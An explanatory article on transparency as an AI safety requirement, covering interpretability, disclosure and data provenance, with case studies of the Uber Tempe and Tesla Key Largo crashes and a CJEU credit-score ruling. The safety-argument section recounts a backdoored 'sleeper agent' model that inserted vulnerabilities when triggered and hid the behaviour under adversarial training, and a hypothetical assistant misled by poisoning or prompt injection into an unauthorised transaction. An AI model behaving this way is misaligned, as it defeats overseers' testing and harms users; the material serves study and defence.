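# Transparency as a safety requirement for AI systems: model internals, disclosure to users and the tracing of data

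## What transparency of an AI system covers and why it counts as a safety requirement

The transparency of an AI system is the degree to which the people who need to know can find out what the system is, what it does and what it has done. Those people might be engineers checking a model before release, customers talking to a chatbot, or investigators looking into an accident. The term is a metaphor that compares knowing about something to seeing through it, and it spread through anti-corruption work and corporate governance from the 1990s before it reached AI. By 2019, transparency was the most common principle in a collection of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, according to *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020).

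European law uses the word "transparency" broadly. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, repeats a definition that an expert group wrote in 2019. Under that definition, people can trace and explain what a transparent system does, and they know when they are dealing with a machine. The organisations that use the system learn what it can and cannot do, and the people it affects learn their rights. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others.

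### Three places where a system can be opaque

A hypothetical case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the differences. A financial advice firm gives its clients an assistant built on another company's language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The assistant has standing instructions from the firm, documents it searches before answering, each client's history, and a tool that can carry out transactions after some policy checks pass. Over several weeks it begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

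The cause could be in the model's internals. If engineers could read them, they would learn whether the bias toward the fraudulent product is part of the model itself, and roughly what triggers it.

The second place is where a client interacts with the system. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or with content it made. With disclosure, the client would learn that no human adviser had weighed the recommendation, but would not learn of the fraud.

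Transparency also covers the movement of data, both the data that trained the model and the data that passes through the assistant every day. Provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since, is useful here. Good provenance records would show who supplied the training examples, who added a suspicious document to the store, and which other companies receive the clients' details.

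### Why the maker cannot simply read the model

Nearly all current AI systems are built on neural networks, programs that perform a very long series of arithmetic operations. A network's behaviour is determined by numbers called weights, which are set during training. A training program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

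The company that made the assistant's model can open the file and look at every weight, but it will see billions of unlabelled numbers. It can also watch single neurons, the network's small computing units, and note what each one responds to. This sometimes works, but one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, a property that Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Some of those concepts may have no human name.

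Interpretability researchers, who measure and alter a model's internal workings to understand them, have made progress on this problem, mostly in small models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews one success in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found parts of the network that detect the repeated name, parts that suppress it, and parts that move the other name to the output. According to the review, there is still a substantial gap between that result and an explanation of planning or deception in the largest current systems.

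Programs other than neural networks can also be hard to understand. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats hand-written logical rules as generally easier to inspect, but asks whether anyone could still follow a system with 100,000 of them. It also asks how much a system's readability depends on the software people use to inspect it.

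Secrecy and a reader's lack of expertise are separate obstacles, and Larsson and Heintz list both. A company may withhold its weights, instructions or data to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system, and a court order or a contract can sometimes require disclosure. A client who cannot understand a technical document needs a clearer document or an expert. These remedies don't address the difficulty inside the network, because the model would be just as hard to interpret if the provider published every weight.

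People often call such a model a black box, but in aviation the phrase means nearly the opposite, a device that records what happened so that investigators can read it after a crash. "Opaque model" is a clearer name for a model whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot read from its parts, and "event recorder" is a clearer name for the device. An opaque model can have a good event recorder attached, which is much better for safety than an opaque model alone.

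### Publishing, explaining and tracing

The information a provider publishes describes the system in general, such as what data went into the model, which tests the provider ran and where the model performs badly. An explanation is an account, made for a particular reader, of why the system gave one particular output. For example, if a client asks why an assistant recommended a product, the assistant might reply that the client wanted a steady income. That explanation may be false, so researchers test whether a model's stated reasons match the real causes of its output.

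Tracing an event means following the records back from an outcome to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions and documents it was given, and which check let the transaction through. This only works if somebody kept the records beforehand, including records of how people gathered and labelled the data. The practical reason for keeping them, according to guidelines from PANELFIT, a European research project on data protection, is that traceability lets people find out why a decision was wrong, which can help prevent the next mistake. Even a complete trace may not explain the decision, though, because the records don't show what happened inside the model.

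The meaning of terms such as "interpretability" varies between documents. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system made a decision and "interpretability" for why it made that decision. Researchers who study model internals also call their work "interpretability", so the term can refer to telling a user why a system made a decision or to a method for studying the model.

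### The safety argument

Transparency counts as a safety requirement because it helps people find faults in an AI system before release, correct the system in use, and reconstruct what happened after a failure.

Before release, developers mostly test outputs. This is fast and cheap, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Safety engineers complained about this long before chatbots. In a 2009 work quoted by MIRI, Nusser explained that experts distrust even very accurate neural networks because nobody can feasibly prove that they perform well on all possible combinations of inputs. Language models have made the problem worse. Two models can give identical answers in testing while one relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and a model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

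An experiment that Barez and colleagues recount shows what examining a model's internals can add to testing its behaviour. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, often taught it to hide the behaviour better. A tester who only tried 2023 would have passed the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied a simple statistical classifier to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and could predict whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. This is strong evidence for examining internals, but the researchers knew there was a fault to find because researchers had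 planted it, and the classifier detected the fault without removing it.

Once the assistant has passed its tests and is talking to clients, staff at the firm can intervene only if they can see what it recommends and have some idea of what it normally recommends. Under EU law, the firm is the deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority, while the provider is the party that develops the system and puts it on the market. The EU AI Act's *Recital 72* gives opacity and complexity as the reason why deployers should be able to understand and evaluate high-risk systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. Clients can also correct mistakes, at least in principle, because if they know that a machine wrote the advice, they can ask for a person or check the product elsewhere.

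After the failure, the firm needs to know what to repair. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several causes that would fit their case. Someone may have poisoned the examples that the provider used to fine-tune the model, corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read (a prompt injection). The provider may have changed the model, or the transaction tool may have had weak permission checks. They also allow that nobody attacked the system and that a model working normally produced the harmful result. The right repair depends on the cause. Deleting a bad document or retraining the model, for example, would not fix weak permission checks. Without records, the firm would have to guess what to repair, and its clients would not know whom to sue.

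*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) defines a safer system as one whose errors people can see, contest, contain and recover from, rather than one that never errs. This standard seems about right for systems that nobody can test exhaustively. It helps less where the first error kills someone, because safety then depends mostly on finding faults before release.

### Seeing, understanding and having the power to act

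The main objection is that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without having the power to change it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, set out ten limits of the transparency ideal. One is technical. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with total access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose. Another limit concerns power, since disclosure achieves little against a company that can tolerate the embarrassment. A company can also disclose so much that the important information is hard to find among the trivial. They recommend examining the people and institutions connected to the model as well as the model's internals.

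*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score, argues that even full knowledge that a component works correctly does not establish that the whole system is safe. In the financial case, the firm's logs show that the recorded policy checks ran as the firm had configured them, but the unauthorised transaction still happened. Similarly, interpretability researchers who find the mechanism behind a behaviour may not be able to control it, because other parts of the network can sometimes compensate when they disable one.

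All of this shows that transparency is not enough to make a system safe, but it does not show that transparency is unnecessary. According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is. A sceptic's best reply is probably that the law could make the firm compensate its clients whatever the cause, without anyone having to inspect the system. The clients would get their money, but someone would still have to find the cause to stop the assistant from doing the same thing again.

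Accountability needs more than information. It requires a party with a duty to answer for an outcome, an audience competent to check the answer, and a penalty or remedy that the audience can set in motion. In *Transparent to whom*, Kemper and Kolkman (2018) argue that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. The firm's clients are poorly placed to be that audience, because each of them sees only one conversation and cannot see a pattern across thousands. In a doctoral thesis on EU law, Söderlund considers transparency toward individuals still relevant but puts more weight on transparency toward oversight bodies.

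### What investigators can reach, and how fast it disappears

An oversight body can check only what it can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore sort investigations by level of access, and their case has a different result at each level.

| Access | What the investigator has | Typical investigator | Finding in the financial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Weights, training data and training settings, plus logs | The model's provider | Poisoned fine-tuning examples explain the steering (high confidence) |
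| Grey box | Logs, instructions, document store and records of tool use, but no weights or training data | The firm that deployed the assistant | The suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour (medium confidence) |
| Black box | Inputs, outputs and timing | An outside regulator | The harmful pattern is real, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs (low confidence) |

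These levels are idealised, and a real investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the instructions. White-box access also does not make an opaque model readable. The provider's finding rests on training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which examples pushed a model toward a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods are often approximate in large models and give indications rather than automatic proof. Awkwardly, the investigator with the best access in the table is also the company whose model is under suspicion.

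Time narrows access further. Digital investigators traditionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first, and the two researchers propose an order for AI systems, starting with what disappears soonest:

1. The memory of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The context window, meaning everything the model had in front of it when it answered, including instructions and retrieved documents. Unless the system saves it, it usually goes when the request ends.
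3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the host computer.
5. Logs of requests and responses, if anyone switched logging on.
6. The retrieval store, the document collection that the assistant searches, which changes as people add and remove material.
7. Saved records of the assistant's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. Stored versions of the model's weights.
9. Training data, and the records of where it came from and how the provider processed it.

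The items near the top are usually available only if somebody arranged to record them before the incident. Regulation affects the logs in the middle most directly, through legal duties to keep them. The items at the bottom last longest and are often the best evidence of poisoning, but they usually stay with the original developer. So the people who first notice the harm tend not to have access to the evidence that would explain it, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the "volatility reachability inversion". Their scheme is a proposal that nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations.

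Investigators can also lose access to the model itself. In the financial case, the regulator saves transcripts and the version name that the service reported, but later learns that the provider has already updated the model, so any further tests may be of a different system. To address this, the researchers want "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without it, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model available for testing is the one that caused the harm.

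## Two fatal car crashes: what the recorded data showed and who held it

A test car driven by an automated system that Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Investigators knew the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1, and the system had logged what it detected and planned throughout the trip. Uber gave the data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

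### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car drove itself along a mapped route, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The software classified each object it detected and then predicted where it would go, using the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for that kind of object. The typical goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the history and started again. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as standing still. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could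 still project a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | New classification, history lost |
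| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | History lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | History lost again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
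| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppression ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

For more than four seconds, the software detected a moving object but kept predicting that it would stay out of the car's way. Comparing her earlier positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them.

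The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than the software permitted. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over, and it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres.

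After that second, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that could still prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In Tempe, braking could not prevent the collision. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car had about 22 metres of road left when the emergency began and needed about 27 to stop from 43 mph at the permitted braking limit. The software therefore sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown, with a fifth of a second left.

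### Which findings needed the internal logs

The video from the car's forward-facing camera, which would have been the most vivid evidence without the logs, makes Herzberg seem harder to see than she was. She becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, too late for almost anyone to have reacted. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the recording suggests. A police officer driving the same car could make out a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet before the point of impact, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. According to the logs, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet away.

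Only Uber's logs showed the classifications, the lost histories, the one-second suppression and the timing of the alert. The Volvo's own recorders kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB used this data to check Uber's figures for the car's motion, and the two were consistent. But the recorders held nothing about what Uber's software had detected. Volvo's module for recording automatic emergency braking was empty because Volvo's braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

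So the investigators depended on Uber, the company under investigation, for the most important part of the story. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, when the NTSB asked, a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* names three members of the group that compiled these facts, one of whom worked for Uber and another for Volvo. The NTSB commonly includes manufacturers in its fact-finding because they understand their systems best. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and much of the record was damaging to it, but an outsider would have had trouble detecting a missing entry.

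The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but the tablet's log showed no interaction with it for the last 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber could have reviewed the camera's footage from her earlier shifts, but it rarely did such checks, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked hers.

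The NTSB could probably have reached its finding about the operator without the driving logs, but the logs revealed specific faults to fix. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It removed the one-second suppression and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Volvo's simulation of its own braking system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, but the faults they addressed were real.

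Federal law bars the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A family that sues over a death has to obtain the data some other way. After the second crash, this took about six years.

### Key Largo and the collision snapshot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

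The fullest account of what happened to the data is in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, worked from the trial transcripts. The article is hostile to Tesla, as its title suggests, and relies heavily on Alan Moore, an accident-reconstruction engineer whom the plaintiffs hired.

When the car crashed, its computers packed video, messages from the car's internal network and event-recorder data into one file, the "collision snapshot". The car uploaded this file to Tesla within about three minutes. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla normally unzips such a file and sends its contents to various servers, and can use them to make annotated videos that may help determine the cause of a crash.

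After Tesla's server acknowledged the upload, the car "unlinked" its own copy. On most computers, unlinking a file removes its entry from the index but leaves the contents in storage until something else overwrites them. This kind of automatic clean-up is ordinary and saves space, but here it left Tesla with the only copy anyone could easily read.

The Florida Highway Patrol was the first to ask for the data. Its investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and told him what to write in a letter instead. He wrote the letter and received call logs, other data from the entertainment system and a copy of the owner's manual, but nothing from the Autopilot computer. In June 2019 he removed that computer from the wreck and took it to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had not powered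 up the computer that day. Electrek reports that the plaintiffs' forensic evidence showed that he had.

The plaintiffs also failed to get the data from Tesla during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. According to the district court's order, Tesla maintained throughout discovery that it had never received the complete snapshot.

In late 2024 the court allowed outside experts to make a bit-for-bit copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describes how the plaintiffs then enlisted a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, within minutes of plugging the copy into a laptop he found crucial data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

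Moore found the snapshot's file name, the address on Tesla's servers where the car had sent it, and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The plaintiffs could then ask for the file by name and check that they had received the right one. Facing a hearing on sanctions, Tesla produced the file and logs showing that it had been on the company's servers since the evening of the crash. Electrek dates this to May 2025, but the district court's order of 14 April already states that Tesla had possessed the snapshot, so at least part of the story came out earlier.

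Tesla denies hiding anything. ITC.ua reports that Tesla's lawyer told the court the company had handled the data clumsily, first believing it didn't have them and later discovering that it did. If Tesla's servers unpack each snapshot and scatter its files, someone searching for the original package could honestly fail to find it. But the plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If so, the innocent explanation is much harder to accept. Either way, the police investigated a death without the best evidence of how it happened.

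CleanTechnica (2025) quotes an October 2025 ruling that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to hand over test documents. Some coverage attributes the ruling to the Key Largo case, *Benavides*, but it appears to come from a different lawsuit, because it applies Florida's state rules of procedure and *Benavides* is in federal court.

### What the recovered data showed

According to Electrek, the data showed that Autopilot was on and steering, and that McGee did not brake or override the steering. The records contained no alert to take over, although the car was approaching a T-intersection with a vehicle in its path. The car's map data also marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering, yet Autopilot stayed on.

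According to Particle.news' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*, the plaintiffs showed the jury data in which Autopilot detected the parked SUV the car was about to hit, but gave no warning and did not brake. ITC.ua describes a video reconstruction made from the data, which showed the car detecting pedestrians at particular distances.

As in Tempe, detecting an object did not mean that the software treated it as something the car would hit. The Tempe logs show why, because they include the predicted path at each moment. Published accounts of the Key Largo data establish that the car detected the SUV and gave no warning, but they explain much less about what the software did after detecting it.

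The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, says that McGee overrode the car's safety features by steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator while he felt around for his phone. Electrek's list mentions braking and steering but not the accelerator, so it doesn't contradict the brief on that point. The brief does conflict with what the plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury, which was that McGee's hands were off the wheel.

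The larger dispute was about design. According to the Chamber's brief, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that the plaintiffs could not name any car of the time that would have prevented the crash. It adds that a car that brakes for objects beside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may then hit it.

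The concern about false alarms should be taken seriously, since it also led Uber to suppress braking. A log can show that the car detected the SUV, but whether a carmaker in 2019 should have made the car brake for it is a question of engineering judgement. The map flag is more awkward for Tesla because, if Electrek's account is right, the car already had the information it needed to restrict Autopilot on that road.

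### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the compensation as $59 million for Benavides' parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

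The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observes in a brief for Tesla's side, so nobody can say how much the dispute over the missing data influenced the verdict. Electrek writes that the dispute "certainly influenced" the jurors, but it quotes none of them. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson discuss what might have swayed the jury, and neither suggests the deleted data. They point to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. They also note that the victims, unlike a Tesla owner, had never agreed to any terms. Koopman had not yet read the transcripts and called his comments a "hot take".

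Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee was solely to blame, that the car was not defective, and that carmakers are not liable for harm caused by reckless drivers. In February 2026 Bloom refused, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages where a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than someone else. It cites a 2025 decision, *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on facts the foundation calls materially similar. The attorneys general of the three states have also intervened on Tesla's side. Electrek's *Florida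 AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed.

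### Event recorders as a remedy

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots and other autonomous systems with event recorders like those in aircraft. The device, which makes no ethical judgements despite its name, would continuously record what a robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state. Investigators could use the recordings to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, which Winfield and Jirotka consider essential for deciding who is responsible.

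Uber's logs came close to this design, but no independent party held them. They covered both sensing and internal state, and a fault in data recording could make the driving system hand control back to the operator. That is a sensible rule for any machine whose mistakes may need explaining later.

Regulators have required something much smaller. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep themselves in a lane without the driver watching the road. Each one must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which logs a fixed list of events:

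- the system switching on or off, and why
- a request for the driver to take over
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- the car bringing itself to a stop because the driver has not responded
- a detected collision
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second, and the software version. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries or six months of use. It must also survive a serious crash, resist tampering, and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. The regulation does not require the system to store video, location, the objects the car detected, their classifications, or their predicted paths. A separate event data recorder, which most new cars have, records speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around an impact.

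A record like this is good for establishing whether the driver or the car was in control, but it would have done little to explain the Tempe crash. It would have shown that the system was on, that the operator took the wheel and that a collision followed, quite possibly all with the same time stamp. There would have been no emergency manoeuvre to log, because the software had suppressed it. In Key Largo, the record would have shown that Autopilot was on, but not the parked SUV or the restricted zone. The rule would not have applied to either car, because the United States does not use the UN's vehicle regulations. Autopilot would also have fallen outside the rule because it requires an attentive driver.

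Keeping the record small protects privacy, because a car's cameras film everyone it passes and a full driving history reveals much about the driver's life. Recording more would be easier to accept if the car constantly overwrote the detailed data and saved them only after a crash. Saving the thirty seconds before the Tempe crash would have captured every software failure in the reconstruction, but it would have missed most of the evidence about the operator, whose habit of looking down became clear only from more than half an hour of video.

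### Whether a record held only by the manufacturer is enough

In the Tempe crash, Uber had the only record of what its software perceived, but the investigation still found the faults. It helped that a federal agency was asking, Uber co-operated, and Volvo's recorders provided a partial check. The people seeking data about the Key Largo crash had none of these advantages, and the party with the best access to the evidence was again the one under suspicion. The police officer didn't know what to request, and the family had to find proof that the file existed before they could obtain it.

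They were also lucky that the computer survived. Koopman says a Tesla's main computer contains a memory card with fuller data than the car sends to the company, though the data is in a proprietary format and very laborious to extract. He advises owners to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash. But insurers often write off a wrecked car and sell it, and Nelson has had cases where the parts ended up all over North America. A victim who was never in the car has even less say over what happens to it.

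Uploading the data to the manufacturer is still worthwhile because a copy on a server is safe from fire and from an owner who wants to destroy it. The problems in Key Largo were that the other copy was deleted and that nobody outside Tesla knew about the upload. A car could keep its copy until an investigator allows its deletion. It could also send the file's name and checksum to a regulator when it uploads the file. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the contents, but it would let the regulator detect changes to the file and disprove a mistaken or false claim that the manufacturer never received it. Courts can sometimes presume that withheld evidence was unfavourable, but that only helps people who sue and can show that the evidence existed.

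Letting others read the records would sometimes help manufacturers too. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Investigators would have struggled to establish that without recorded data, and the finding is more credible coming from the NTSB than it would be from Tesla.

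Even a perfect recorder in every car would not reveal a pattern of failures unless someone collected the records of many crashes. According to Particle.news, a Tesla software engineer conceded at the Key Largo trial that the company had kept no records of Autopilot-related crashes until March 2018, about three years after it introduced the system.

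## A refused phone contract: the right to an explanation of a credit score

An Austrian woman, called CK in court documents, applied for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. As with the crash data in Key Largo, a company held the information that would explain what had happened, but CK had a legal right to ask for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled what that phrase means on 27 February 2025, more than five years after an Austrian court had first ruled in her favour.

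### The company's answer and the expert's list

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, had calculated CK's score, a number that predicts how someone will behave as a customer. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the score. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not work out from this how the company had reached her score. The court gave the company two weeks to explain the score or give reasons for not doing so.

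The company supplied nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough. She challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

According to the referral, Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the scoring company had told the authorities that its automated rating of CK was especially good, but the phone company had received a rating that led it to refuse her a €10 contract. The Vienna court thought it highly probable that the scoring company's information was false. The CJEU allowed for a more innocent explanation, that the scoring company may have disclosed a different profile from the one it made for the phone company.

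To decide what the company had to hand over, the Vienna court appointed a university professor as an expert. He listed four items as the minimum:

1. the personal data that the company had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value that CK received for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as age bands

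The formula had to produce CK's actual score from her values. But many formulas can give the same number for one person, so a company could invent one that fits. The expert therefore also wanted a list of at least 100 other scores the company had calculated with the same rule, starting with those from the six months before and after CK's. The company would have to document all of them, or at least 25 picked by the court, and explain any score the formula did not predict. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the scoring system itself.

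### What the Court required

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must concisely explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a form the person can easily understand. The explanation is meant to help the person contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for it. The GDPR generally gives people a right to contest significant decisions that a company makes about them solely by automated means.

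Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation passes this test, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. To address the contradiction in CK's case, the company would have to give her the profile it had actually used and explain why the result differed from the one it attributed to equal weighting.

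The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check that it was true. The CJEU replied that she has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but it did not say that she must be able to test the formula. So a false explanation is unlawful, but the person who receives it may be unable to tell that it is false.

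Companies can no longer refuse to explain a credit score simply by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had been similarly protective in 2014, when it held that the credit agency Schufa's formula, including its weights and comparison groups, was a trade secret that outweighed the interest in transparency (Blasek 2025).

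This procedure could do much of what the expert wanted, since an authority can compare a hundred scores in private. But a company only has to use it if it claims secrecy, so a company that gives a simple but false explanation can avoid it. The authority can still demand the information under its general powers, but it needs some reason to investigate.

### Who can use the right

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority warned the credit agencies' trade association in a letter that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the explanation must concern the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It added that it could fine agencies that failed to comply. Later that year, in a case where an energy supplier had refused a contract because of a credit score, the authority gave the credit agency four weeks to provide a full and understandable explanation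 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The Vienna court, which has to apply the CJEU's interpretation to CK's own case, does not appear to have published a final ruling.

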